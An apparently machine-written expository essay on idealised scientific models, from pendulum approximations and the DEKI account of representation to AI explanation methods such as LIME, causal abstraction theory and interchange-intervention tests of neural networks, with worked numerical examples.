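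Robert Batterman and Collin Rice think a minimal model can explain a system's behaviour even when it shares few features with that system. One of their examples is a computer model of a fluid whose particles hop between points on a hexagonal grid. Real molecules don't move like that, but on a large scale the model flows like a real fluid. Batterman and Rice think we explain this by showing that many different systems flow in the same way whatever their small-scale details.

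Scientists may also use several incompatible models because no single one does everything they want. Chemists, for example, use both valence bond models, which place pairs of electrons between neighbouring atoms, and molecular orbital models, which spread electrons over the whole molecule. Walmsley objects in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization* that Weisberg's description of this practice doesn't fit ensemble modelling, an important way of using many models at once.

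### One falsehood, several purposes

A pendulum of length ℓ at an angle θ from the vertical obeys

d²θ/dt² = −(g/ℓ) sin θ

For small angles in radians, sin θ is close to θ. Replacing one with the other gives the simple equation that also describes the electrical circuit, and with it the period T₀ = 2π√(ℓ/g) for every width of swing. The replacement is false for every angle except zero. The keepers of the clock at Trinity College, Cambridge, work out the error by including the next term of the series sin θ = θ − θ³/6 + … If the pendulum swings A radians to either side, θ is roughly A sin ωt. The cube of sin ωt equals ¾ sin ωt plus a faster oscillation, which we can ignore here. Substituting this into the equation gives ω² ≈ (g/ℓ)(1 − A²/8), and since the period is 2π/ω,

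T ≈ T₀(1 + A²/16)

The table compares this estimate with the exact period. Its last column shows how much time a clock would lose if its maker relied on T₀.

| Swing to either side | Exact period is longer than T₀ by | Estimate from A²/16 | Clock loses per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) | 0.016 per cent | 0.016 per cent | 13 seconds |
| 30 degrees | 1.7 per cent | 1.7 per cent | 25 minutes |
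| 90 degrees | 18 per cent | 15 per cent | 3 hours 40 minutes |

A student who times ten swings of a one-metre pendulum at 0.05 radians can ignore the error in the small-swing formula, which is about 3 thousandths of a second in 20 seconds. The same proportional error makes a clock a minute and a half slow after a week. The clockmaker can cancel a constant error by shortening the pendulum slightly. But if the swing later widens to 0.06 radians, the clock loses another 6 seconds a day, which the small-swing formula can't account for because it leaves out the effect of the swing's width on its period.

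Sullivan describes a model of nitrogen pollution that had political consequences. The Dutch health institute RIVM built it in 2021 and, to save computation, let nitrogen from roads travel only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The modellers later had to drop this limit because it made the model attribute too much of the pollution to farms. The limit might have had little effect on an estimate of pollution right beside a motorway.

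In 2020, Wendy Parker based an account of model evaluation on this dependence on purpose. Parker asks whether a model is adequate for a purpose, which depends on who will use it, by what method and in what circumstances, as well as on how well it matches the target. A perfect storm forecast is inadequate if it can't be computed before the storm arrives. Adequacy is therefore broader than faithfulness, and Nguyen and Frigg agree that accuracy isn't a model's only virtue. But if the purpose is to reach a true conclusion about the target, the model has to be accurate enough about whatever that conclusion depends on.

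### From features of the model to claims about the target

According to inferential accounts, users draw conclusions from models, but these accounts barely explain how to convert a false feature of a model into a true claim. In *The Turn of the Valve*, Frigg and Nguyen make this conversion a separate step in their DEKI account (denotation, exemplification, keying up and imputation). Their example is a hydraulic machine built by the economists Bill Phillips and Walter Newlyn, in which water flowing through pipes, tanks and valves represents money flowing through an economy.

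The plumbing first needs an interpretation, which pairs features of the machine one to one with features of an economy. The flow of water stands for the flow of money, a valve's setting for the tax rate, and the level in a certain tank for the bank's reserves. The interpretation also sets a scale, such as a million units of currency to the litre. On this account, a model is an object together with its interpretation. It can portray an economy even if no such economy exists, just as nineteenth-century models portrayed the ether.

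The machine represents a real economy, say Britain's, if and only if it meets four conditions:

1. The machine denotes the British economy, and parts of it may denote parts of that economy.
2. It exemplifies certain features, which means that it has them and also refers to them. A paint shop's swatch exemplifies royal blue in this way. The swatch is rectangular too, but in a paint shop it doesn't refer to that. The machine has no tax revenue in the literal sense, but it has revenue under the interpretation when water flows into the treasury's tank.
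3. It comes with a key, which translates the exemplified features into features that the target might have.
4. It imputes at least one of the translated features to the target. (Strictly, the user does this.)

Suppose turning the tax valve raises the flow that stands for national income from 2 to 2.2 litres a minute. Under the interpretation, income has risen by 10 per cent. Depending on the key, the user might apply that figure to Britain unchanged or, more cautiously, infer a rise of between 5 and 15 per cent, or simply a rise. Any of these claims may be false. The model is accurate if the target has the features the user imputes to it.

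Some keys are conventions, such as reading red on the Tube map as the Central line. Others need theory and experiment. Nguyen and Frigg describe a limit key for models in mechanics. For the drawbridge stunt, they prove that the path of a sphere through air approaches its path in a vacuum as air resistance shrinks to zero, so the real path must be close to the model's if the real resistance is small enough.

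A pendulum's period likewise approaches T₀ as the swing gets narrower. To say how close it is, we can use the correction above and write the key as follows, with A in radians:

K("the period is T₀") = "the period is between T₀ and T₀(1 + A²/15)", for swings of up to 30 degrees

Using 15 instead of 16 leaves room for the small terms omitted from the estimate. For a one-metre pendulum that swings 30 degrees to either side, the key converts 2.006 seconds into a range of 2.006 to 2.043 seconds, which contains the exact period of 2.041 seconds.

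Limit keys don't work for every feature. A frictionless pendulum swings for ever, but one with any friction, however slight, eventually stops. Reducing the friction only delays this. So the frictionless model can give the period over the next minute but not the pendulum's position next year. Nguyen and Frigg admit that modellers can rarely check all their idealisations in this way. The stunt planner can do the mathematics for air resistance but has to rely on judgement about the difference between a car and a sphere.

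### Whether a key can rescue any model

Nguyen and Frigg let any operation that transforms features serve as a key, so it seems the right key could make any model accurate. For example, Thomson's model spreads an atom's positive charge evenly. If a key translates "spread evenly" as "concentrated in a tiny nucleus", the result is true of the atom and the model counts as accurate.

Nguyen and Frigg say that their account leaves the key unspecified, and that scientists supply it using background theory, observation and the aims of their inquiry. That is reasonable for a definition of representation, but anyone who wants to know whether a model is faithful still has to judge the key. The key for Thomson's atom is easy to reject because the conclusion comes entirely from the key. We could reach the same conclusion by attaching a similar key to a model with the charge in a ring, so we learn nothing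 from studying the model.

A key fitted to data can still capture a real connection. The shipbuilder's rules, for example, came partly from experiments in which William Froude dragged planks through a tank. Similarly, someone who times a pendulum swinging 90 degrees to either side might adopt the key "multiply T₀ by 1.18". This key works for pendulums of any length at that width, because the ratio of the exact period to T₀ depends only on the width of the swing. At 60 degrees, the exact period is only 7 per cent longer than T₀, so the same key gives an answer that is 10 per cent too high. We can test whether a key captures a real connection by trying it on cases that were not used to choose it. For the test to be fair, the user has to fix the key and its range before seeing the results.

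### Explaining with falsehoods

A false model may give true predictions without explaining them. Many philosophers think an explanation must be true at least about what makes a difference to the thing explained. Strevens allows idealisations to distort only what makes no difference. Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa argue that we don't need the falsehood in the ideal gas law to learn that the forces between molecules hardly matter. We can use a more accurate equation with terms for those forces, and see that the terms become tiny at low pressure.

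Catherine Elgin and Potochnik give falsehoods a larger role. Elgin holds that a model can provide understanding if it is true enough for the purpose. Potochnik's examples include a model of vampire bats, which feed hungry neighbours with blood from their own meals. The model treats this as a repeated game in which bats do better in the long run by returning favours. It also assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. In real colonies, chance and sexual reproduction affect which traits spread, so the model distorts things that make a difference. Potochnik thinks the model helps by distorting these influences, which would otherwise hide the effect of reciprocity. Wayne, in *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization*, similarly argues that we can't restrict explanation to harmless idealisations.

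The two sides are partly answering different questions. Chance events in a finite colony don't matter for explaining why returning favours can be beneficial, and the model is right about what does. They may matter a great deal for explaining why one particular colony shares blood, but we can't tell from the model alone whether they do. The grid model of a fluid also relies on a truth about what matters, which is that the flow doesn't depend on the molecular details.

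Bohr's model of the atom is a harder case for those who require explanations to be true. Alisa Bokulich argues that it explains hydrogen's behaviour even though its orbits are fictions. Bohr used the orbits to derive the atom's energy levels, which weakens the possible reply that the model explains the spectrum only through those levels, which quantum mechanics retains.

### Simplified explanations of AI systems

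LIME, a popular method for explaining AI systems, produces a simplified model of a single decision. To explain why a system refused a loan, it makes many copies of the application, changes details such as income or debt, and records the system's decision on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to these decisions, with copies more like the original counting more, and reports the features with the largest weights. The small-swing formula is a similar approximation, since θ is the straight line that best matches sin θ near zero.

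LIME explains an AI system's output by approximating the system with a weighted sum of input features. Critics say this is only a rationalisation, because the sum works nothing like the original system and sometimes gives different answers. In 2022 the philosopher Will Fleisher replied that idealised scientific models share these faults but still provide understanding. LIME simplifies the system, as the ideal gas law simplifies a gas. It also marks some features as irrelevant and highlights one causal pattern among many. In one case, it showed that a program for telling wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background.

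Sullivan objects that Fleisher shows what such methods aim to do but not whether they succeed. To separate idealisation from deception, Sullivan asks what an explanation is for, what kind of idealisation it uses and what justifies that kind. The explanation must also pass a test, and its users must understand its purpose and limits.

For explanations that are supposed to be minimal models, Sullivan considers two main tests. Let b be the AI system and e the simplified model. The stricter test on outputs requires the two to agree on every input:

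b(x) = e(x) for every x

The other test concerns the features that the explanation calls irrelevant. If X is the set of all the input's features and I the set of supposedly irrelevant ones, removing any of the latter must leave the decision unchanged:

b(X − Y) = b(X) for every Y ⊂ I

Researchers can relax either test by requiring it to hold only with some minimum probability. In one comparison that Sullivan cites, the best method approached 85 per cent agreement with the original system, and LIME often scored lower. Even full agreement wouldn't be enough, since two networks can compute the same outputs in different ways. Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied the second test, but other researchers had made LIME's explanations hide the feature that mattered most.

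The second test can also pass two conflicting explanations. Suppose a bank's system refuses anyone who has high debts or has missed a payment, and an applicant has done both. An explanation that cites only the debts passes, because the system would still refuse the applicant without the missed payment. One that cites only the missed payment passes for the same reason. An applicant who acts on only one of them will be refused again.

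Sullivan suggests that using several explanation methods together might work better, much as chemists use incompatible models. In one study, attacks designed to fool LIME didn't work on SHAP, another method for scoring features, although attacks designed for SHAP affected LIME. But this would require a rule for combining explanations that disagree, and several explanations at once can confuse users.

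The purpose also determines which distortions are acceptable. A loan applicant who wants to know why a system rejected them needs an accurate explanation, while one who wants a loan next time needs advice that will work. If the system rejected the applicant mainly because of gender, advice to pay off debts leaves out the main reason. Sullivan accepts this omission as long as the applicant knows they are getting advice, but the advice deceives anyone who takes it as the reason for the rejection. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues showed in a user study that explanations can deceive even when they follow the field's recommended practice.

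## Causal abstraction: preserving the effects of interventions

Doctors once treated the total amount of cholesterol in the blood as a cause of heart disease. But when researchers used diets to raise or lower patients' totals, a higher total seemed to increase heart disease in some trials and reduce it in others. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) trace the conflict to the two kinds of cholesterol that make up the total. According to the medical consensus they cite, low-density lipoprotein (LDL) raises the risk and high-density lipoprotein (HDL) lowers it, so two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects.

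Suppose that, in invented units, risk = 2 × LDL − HDL. A patient with 150 of LDL and 50 of HDL has a total of 200 and a risk of 250. With 100 of each, the total is still 200 but the risk is 100. "Set the total to 200" therefore has no definite effect on risk. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines called an instruction like this an ambiguous manipulation. Every patient has a well-defined total, but a model that treats the total as a cause can't predict the effect of changing it.

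The sum would work if both kinds of cholesterol had the same effect per unit. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a more general version for linear models, in which the causes may act differently as long as their effects add up to the same amount. Imagine two taps that fill two tanks. One tap sends three quarters of its water to tank A and the rest to tank B, while the other splits its water equally. A litre from either tap adds a litre to the tanks altogether, so the total in the tanks depends only on the total from the taps, although the level in tank A doesn't. With n causes, m effects and a total effect of *a* for each cause, the average effect changes by an/m for each unit of the average cause. (The paper prints a/m, leaving out the n.)

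Another repair is to restrict the interventions. If every diet keeps LDL at three times HDL, risk is always 1.25 times the total, and setting the total to 200 gives a risk of 250. The model also fits people who follow no diet, provided their LDL is three times their HDL.

### Matching interventions on two levels

Causal abstraction makes this requirement general. Let L be a detailed causal model and H a simpler one. Write L(i) for the values that L's variables take under an intervention i, and H(j) for the values that H's variables take under an intervention j. Rubenstein and colleagues call H an exact transformation of L if

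τ(L(i)) = H(ω(i)) for every allowed intervention i on L

The state map τ turns values of L's variables into values of H's variables, for example by adding LDL to HDL. The intervention map ω turns each allowed intervention on L into one on H. On the left, we intervene on the detailed model, run it and then summarise the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and run the simple model. The condition has the same form as the one for grouping the states of a changing system, with an intervention in place of a step in time. In the original definition, both sides are probability distributions, because influences from outside the model can vary.

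Doing nothing counts as an intervention. The map ω must also send at least one intervention on the detailed model to each allowed intervention on H. If ω sends both of the patients' diets to "set the total to 200", the condition fails because its left side is a risk of 250 for one diet and 100 for the other, while its right side is the same for both.

The map ω must also preserve the order of interventions. One intervention comes before another if the second fixes every variable the first does, at the same values, and possibly others. Suppose a customer has two bank accounts, one that always holds £100 and one whose balance varies, and the simple model contains only their sum. Emptying the second account fixes the sum at £100. Emptying the first account as well fixes it at zero. In the detailed model, the customer can take the second step without undoing the first, but in the simple model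 "set the sum to 100" and "set the sum to 0" contradict each other. The sums match in both models, so only the rule about order excludes this translation. Without that rule, ω could translate doing nothing in the detailed model into an intervention on the simple one.

Some useful simplifications preserve the effects of interventions. We can drop variables that affect nothing else in the model. If the model has no causal loops, we can also drop variables that nobody intervenes on. We can also replace some processes with their final states. Suppose that two rooms share a wall, and that each hour a room's temperature becomes half its previous value, plus a quarter of its neighbour's, plus 5 degrees from a heater. Both rooms settle at 20 degrees. A simple model of this final state sets each temperature to 10 degrees plus half the other. If we hold one room at 10 degrees, the other settles at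 15 in both models. The simple model contains a causal loop, but the detailed one does not, because its temperatures affect only later temperatures.

### Closing the loopholes

Beckers and Halpern (2018) found in *Abstracting Causal Models* that exact transformation accepts models that are plainly not simplifications of each other. They proposed four stricter relations, each adding to the one before.

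| Relation | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Uniform transformation | The condition holds whatever the probabilities of the outside influences |
| τ-abstraction | τ determines ω, and τ reaches every state of H |
| Strong abstraction | Every intervention on H is allowed, and so is every intervention on L that has a counterpart |
| Constructive abstraction | Separate groups of L's variables correspond to separate variables of H |

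Probabilities matter because, without variation in the outside influences, even unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other. Suppose one model describes a thermostat and the other an election, the outside influences on each are fixed at a single setting, and the only intervention allowed is doing nothing. Each model then has only one possible outcome, and τ can map either outcome to the other. A uniform transformation must also work for every other setting of the outside influences, and the transformation between these two models doesn't.

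But the freedom to choose ω leaves another loophole. Suppose the total and the risk are unconnected in a simple model of cholesterol, and ω translates "LDL 150, HDL 50" as "set the total to 200 and the risk to 250". With a similar translation for every other diet, the condition always holds, because the intervention on the simple model sets the risk directly. A model in which cholesterol has no effect on risk is therefore a uniform transformation of one in which it does. Beckers and Halpern give an example of two models with two variables each. The second variable copies the first in one model and is independent of it in the other, yet each model is a uniform transformation of the other.

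They close this loophole by deriving ω from τ. An intervention on L fixes the values of some variables. We apply τ to every combination of values for L's variables that includes those fixed values, even combinations that the equations rule out. If the results are exactly the combinations that some intervention on H would allow in the same way, that is the corresponding intervention. Otherwise there is none. The diet with 150 of LDL and 50 of HDL leaves the risk free, so its counterpart is "set the total to 200", and ω can no longer match it with an intervention that also sets the risk. The model without an effect now fails, as does any other model whose only variables are the total and the risk.

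Some interventions on the detailed model have no counterpart in the simple one. In another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, 99 voters belong to three groups of 33, and the simple model contains only each group's number of votes in favour. Forcing one voter to vote in favour rules out a count of zero in that group but allows any count from 1 to 33. No intervention on the count does this, so the simple model can't be used to work out the effect. It can still be used to work out the effect of a campaign advertisement, as long as the members of each group respond to it in the same way.

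Whether a model is a τ-abstraction may still depend on a convenient choice of interventions. Suppose an object has mass m, speed v and height h, and a simple model contains only its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. If we can only set all three quantities together or leave them all alone, the energy model is a τ-abstraction. A strong abstraction must also handle setting the mass alone. This leaves speed and height free, so every pair of energies is still possible, and the matching intervention in the energy model is to do nothing. But if a 1 kg object moves at 1 metre per second at a height of 1 metre, doubling its mass doubles both energies, from 0.5 and 9.81 joules to 1 and 19.62. The energy model predicts no change, so it isn't a strong abstraction. Beckers and Halpern still consider it sensible and useful for the smaller set of interventions, which seems right for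 anyone who never changes the mass alone.

A model can also fail because some interventions on H make no sense. Suppose H counts the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half of a 100-by-100 picture. The two halves share a quarter of the picture, so if all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, at least 2,500 in the left half are too. We therefore can't set the two counts independently.

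### Separate groups for separate variables

In a constructive abstraction, each variable of H has its own group of L's variables and a map from the values of that group to its own value. The groups don't overlap, and some variables of L may belong to none. Beckers and Halpern expected this to be the most common kind of abstraction in practice.

This definition can distinguish between networks that give the same output for every input. The earlier network computes a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and outputs a − 2b, where each input is 0 or 1. Suppose an algorithm counts the 1s in the input and outputs 1 if the count is exactly 1, and 0 otherwise. We group a and b together and map their values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1) to counts of 0, 1 and 2. Fixing a at 2 and b at 1 makes the network output 0 whatever the inputs, and fixing the count at 2 does the same in the algorithm. The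 outputs also match when we fix the other corresponding values, so the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network.

The second network computes c = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and d = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and outputs c + d. Both c and d are 0 whether the count is 0 or 2, so no map can recover the count from them. The counting algorithm therefore describes only the first network, even though both networks compute the same function. A coarser algorithm that records only whether the inputs differ is a constructive abstraction of both.

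This verdict on the first network depends on ignoring some interventions. If we fix a at 2 and b at 0, a combination no input produces, the output is 2, which the algorithm never gives. Beckers and Halpern require a map that covers every combination of values, so the counting algorithm fails their version. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, allow partial maps, which can leave such combinations out. Their version is easier to satisfy, but a model that satisfies it may not predict what happens when someone puts a network into an unusual state.

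Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use causal abstraction to say when a brain or a network carries out a given computation. The computation must match what would happen in the system under interventions, as well as what actually happens.

Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is also constructive, perhaps under a few minor technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) approaches the question through category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the maps between them. It describes an abstraction as a natural transformation, a family of maps that give the same result whether one intervenes before or after summarising. It also gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive. These count against the conjecture without the technical conditions, but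 Beckers and Halpern never specified those conditions, so a restricted version might be true.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), another categorical treatment, calls constructive abstraction perhaps the paradigmatic notion and shows that one can also define it by how it maps interventions on L onto interventions on H. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) starts from probabilities and the effects of interventions instead of equations, so it doesn't need a separate map ω. These frameworks all keep the basic requirement that the two routes agree, and total cholesterol still fails it.

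### When the match is only approximate

Most scientific models don't meet these conditions exactly. Krzysztof Chalupka and colleagues built a simple model of El Niño, a warming of the Pacific, in which one variable summarises wind speeds across a grid of locations and another summarises sea temperatures. Its predictions about the effect of wind on temperature were only roughly right. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, measure such errors by choosing a distance between states of H and calculating how far apart τ(L(i)) and H(ω(i)) are. The worst-case error is the largest distance over all allowed interventions and all settings of the outside influences. If it is at most α, H is an approximate abstraction of L with tolerance α. An exact abstraction has a tolerance of zero.

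We can also measure the error by its average, or by the probability that it exceeds some threshold. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a model that rounds two numbers down to multiples of ten before adding them. The correct sum of 17 and 25 is 42, which rounds down to 40, but the simple model adds 10 and 20 and gets 30. The model is wrong by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. The average error is therefore 4.5 and the worst-case error is 10. If we test the model only on numbers that end in 0 to 4, both errors are zero.

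The choice of interventions matters even more when τ discards information that affects the outcome. Beckers and colleagues point out that someone who sets a room to 70°F (21°C) doesn't expect one corner to be very hot and the rest freezing, although the average temperature could be the same. They therefore assign probabilities to the different ways of carrying out an intervention on the simple model.

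We can do the same for cholesterol, using the model in which risk is 1.25 times the total, so a total of 200 gives a predicted risk of 250. If nine out of ten diets reach that total with 150 of LDL and 50 of HDL, and the tenth with 100 of each, the average error is 15. If the proportions are reversed, the average error is 135. The worst-case error is 150 in both cases. "Set the total to 200" now has a definite average effect, which is a risk of 235 with the first mix of diets and 115 with the second. But this average depends on the diets in use, so it would mislead a doctor who prescribed a new drug that raises only HDL.

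An accurate approximation of the detailed model can also become inaccurate after simplification. A model that gets one of 99 votes wrong is nearly perfect as a model of the voters. But if the true result is 50 to 49 and τ keeps only the winner, that mistake can make the model predict the wrong winner.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, asks researchers to state the distribution of inputs and interventions before they report an average. For example, one test might swap each internal variable for its value on another input with a probability of 0.1, while a second test uses a probability of 0.5. The second test disturbs the network much more, so a high score on the first doesn't support the same claim as a high score on the second. Sampling also adds uncertainty. By the simplest of Asiaee's formulas, estimating a score to within 2 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence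 takes about 4,600 tests, and the researcher has to fix that number in advance. Someone who keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good needs a wider margin of error.

### A general theory for neural networks

In a trained network, a concept often doesn't have units of its own. Suppose two units hold the values of x₁ and x₂ after a rotation by 20 degrees. Changing x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 0.94 to one unit and subtracts 0.34 from the other. We can't group the units so that one group holds x₁ and the other holds x₂, and holding either unit constant interferes with both variables.

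Geiger and colleagues extend the theory to such cases with interventionals. An ordinary intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant, whereas an interventional may use the old rule to make the new one. For example, setting the tens digit of a number to 7 turns 345 into 375 and 812 into 872. This behaves like an ordinary intervention on a separate variable for the tens digit. The order in which we set the tens and the units doesn't matter, and if we set the tens twice, only the second setting counts. They call a set of operations that obeys these two laws an intervention algebra. Replacing a binary value with its opposite breaks the second law, because doing it twice restores the original value.

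For the rotated units, the theory allows an invertible re-description of the network, here a rotation back by 20 degrees. We fix x₁ in the new description, then translate the result back into activations. Many researchers assume that linear re-descriptions such as rotations are enough to find the concepts in a network. Geiger and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test and also allow non-linear re-descriptions. However, if every re-description is allowed, almost any algorithm could be matched to almost any network.

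They also prove that we can break any grouping used in a constructive abstraction into three steps: dropping variables, merging variables and merging values. Their illustration is a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers:

y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
y₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
y₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
output = ½(y₁ + y₂ + y₃)

For inputs of 7 and 3, the three units have values 4, 0 and 10, and the output is 7. We can replace y₃ with x₁ + x₂, then merge y₁ and y₂ into a single variable that holds both values. Finally, we reduce that variable to whether the first number is at least as large as the second. The algorithm outputs the first number if it is, and the second otherwise.

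Geiger and colleagues present each result as a constructive abstraction of the one before, but the last step fails for interventions on the merged variable. Give the network inputs of 3 and 7, and fix y₁ at 4 and y₂ at 0, as they were for inputs of 7 and 3. The network outputs ½(4 + 0 + 10) = 7. If we tell the algorithm that the first number is larger, it outputs 3. The size of the difference affects the network's output, and the simple variable discards it, much as total cholesterol discards the proportion of LDL. The algorithm gives the right answer for every pair of inputs, so only an intervention inside the network reveals the problem. (The theorem about the three steps is unaffected, because it concerns only the maps.)

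Geiger and colleagues also claim that causal abstraction unifies many interpretability methods, and they support this by restating each method as a test of a simple causal model under a set of interventions. LIME, for example, becomes a test of a model with two variables, the input and the output. The only interventions change the input, and the score is the average disagreement between the AI system and LIME's weighted sum. Methods that test whether an internal component carries an effect from input to output correspond to a chain of three variables.

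The restatements make methods easier to compare by showing which variables and interventions each one covers, but they don't make the methods equally informative. Geiger and colleagues say that LIME reveals nothing meaningful about the causal structure between input and output, even though its score counts as a measure of approximate abstraction. So we learn little from the claim that an algorithm approximately abstracts a network until we know which internal variables the algorithm has and which interventions the researchers tried.

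## Interchange interventions: testing an algorithm against a neural network

To compare a network with an algorithm by intervening on both, researchers have to decide what values to put into the network. They could overwrite an activation with any number, but most numbers would put the network into a state that it never reaches by itself. An interchange intervention instead takes the value from another run of the same network. (Many papers call this activation patching.)

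The Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose we hypothesize that the network adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum S, and then adds the third. For the input 1, 3, 5, the algorithm has S = 4 and outputs 9. For 4, 5, 6, it has S = 9 and outputs 15. If we run the algorithm on 1, 3, 5 again but set S to 9, it outputs 9 + 5 = 14. So if one of the network's units plays the role of S, copying that unit's activation from the run on 4, 5, 6 into the run on 1, 3, 5 should make the network output 14 too.

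The general procedure has five steps:

1. State the algorithm as a causal model, and choose one of its intermediate variables, V.
2. Match V to a part of the network, Z.
3. Run both the algorithm and the network on a base input b and a source input s.
4. Run both on b again, but give V and Z the values they had on s.
5. Check whether the two outputs agree, and repeat with other pairs of inputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs for which they agree:

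IIA = (1/n) · Σ [N(b; Z ← s) = A(b; V ← s)]

Here N(b; Z ← s) is the network's answer on b when Z is set to the value it takes on s, and A(b; V ← s) is the algorithm's answer after the matching change. The sum runs over n base-source pairs, and the square bracket is 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they don't. If base and source are always the same input, the transplant changes nothing and IIA is ordinary accuracy. With different inputs, a network that always gives the right answer can still have a low IIA.

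### A swap worked through

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues build a small network for a task that psychologists use to test abstract reasoning in children and animals. The network is given two pairs of objects and should output "same" if both pairs contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones, and "different" otherwise. For example, the correct answer is "same" for A, A, B, B and for A, B, C, D, but "different" for A, B, C, C. An obvious algorithm works out whether the first pair is equal (V₁) and whether the second is (V₂), then compares V₁ with V₂.

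The network has four inputs, each 0 or 1 here, and two hidden layers of four units. Its weights are

```
W₁ =  1 −1  0  0     W₂ =  1 −1  1  0     W₃ =   1
     −1  1  0  0           1 −1  1  0            1
      0  0  1 −1          −1  1  0  1         −0.99
      0  0 −1  1          −1  1  0  1         −0.99
```

Each row contains the weights from one unit to the units of the next layer. Every layer replaces negative totals with zero, and the answer is "same" if the final output is 0. (The paper prints the last two weights as 0.99, but then the network would answer "different" when both pairs are unequal. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues subtract the corresponding terms in a larger network for the same task.)

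The first two hidden units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are 0 if the first pair is equal, and one of them is 1 if it isn't. The other two units do the same for the second pair. We therefore match V₁ to the first two units and V₂ to the other two. The table shows what happens when we transplant the first two units.

| Run | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output | Answer |
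|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | different |
| Source (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | different |
| Base with the source's first two units | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | same |

The algorithm predicts this result, because V₁ takes the value "unequal" from the source and V₂ is "unequal" on the base, which makes the answer "same". The network had answered "different" on both inputs, so the transplant can't have simply copied the source's answer. The 16 possible inputs give 256 pairs of base and source, and the network and the algorithm agree on all of them.

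If we match V₁ to the second unit alone, IIA falls to 69 per cent. That unit is 1 when the first pair is (0, 1) but 0 when it is (1, 0), so it detects only one of the two ways of being unequal. A score of 69 per cent is only 19 points above what a part of the network with no effect on the output would get. Intervening on such a part never changes the network's output, which is correct for the half of the pairs where V₁ has the same value on base and source, because the algorithm's answer doesn't change there.

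### Learning a rotation

We could find the right units in this network by looking at its weights. Trained networks often mix concepts across units, like the two rotated units in the previous section. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, build a complete network around such a pair, which outputs "true" only when both inputs are 1:

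h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂
output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 (true if positive)

The algorithm stores x₁ as V₁ and x₂ as V₂, and outputs "true" if both are 1. Suppose we match V₁ to h₁, and take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. The algorithm predicts "true", since V₁ becomes 1 and V₂ is already 1. In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94, so the output is −0.26, which means "false". The algorithm and the network agree on the other 15 pairs, so IIA is 94 per cent, and someone who tried only a few pairs could easily miss the mismatch.

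If we rotate the units back by 20 degrees before the transplant and forward again afterwards, all 16 pairs agree. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation when nobody knows it in advance. Let h be the list of activations in one layer, and let R be a matrix with k columns that are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. These columns are the directions in which the network is supposed to store V. The transplant is

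h′ = h_b + R(Rᵀh_s − Rᵀh_b)

where h_b and h_s are the activations on base and source. This gives the base the source's values along the k directions and leaves all perpendicular directions alone. In the two-unit network, k is 1 and R is the single column (0.94, 0.34).

DAS starts with random directions and adjusts them by gradient descent to reduce the loss

L(R) = −Σ log P(A(b; V ← s))

where P is the probability that the network, running on b with h′ in place of h_b, gives to the algorithm's answer. The weights of the network don't change. The researcher has to choose the layer and the subspace size k before training, and usually tries several. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns the size as well.

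Because DAS fits R to make the network and algorithm agree, agreement on the training pairs could come from overfitting, so a fair test uses new pairs. For the equality task, Geiger, Wu and their co-authors generated 640,000 pairs for training and 19,200 for testing, but their results table reports IIA on the training pairs. This probably doesn't matter for their smaller network, since a rotation of 16 activations has only 120 adjustable parameters and could hardly overfit 640,000 pairs.

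They trained ordinary three-layer networks on the equality task, using random vectors as objects, until the networks made no errors, even on objects absent from the training data. With 16 units per layer, DAS found an alignment for both equality relations in the first layer with an IIA of 100 per cent, while a search over blocks of neighbouring units reached only 60 per cent. In the second layer, DAS reached at most 57 per cent, presumably because the network had already begun to combine the two relations there.

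Another algorithm stores the identity of the first object and makes all the comparisons in the last step. It also always gives the right answer, but DAS could not raise its IIA much above 50 per cent, which is chance. The experiment could therefore distinguish between algorithms that would look the same in any test of the network's ordinary answers.

The second experiment used BERT, a language model (a network trained to predict text). The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, as "a man is in a car" follows from "a man is in a taxi". The algorithm first works out whether one word implies the other, then reverses the answer if the sentences contain "not". DAS again reached an IIA of 100 per cent. But when Geiger and colleagues searched for a further rotation inside the subspace for the relation between the words, they found separate parts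 for the two words, with an IIA of 97 or 98 per cent. The test on the relation alone could not reveal that BERT had stored the two words separately, because transplanting both words also transplants the relation between them. The same check on the equality network found no trace of the individual objects.

The BERT figures also come from training pairs, and overfitting is a bigger worry here because the rotation had well over 100,000 adjustable parameters and there were only 24,000 pairs.

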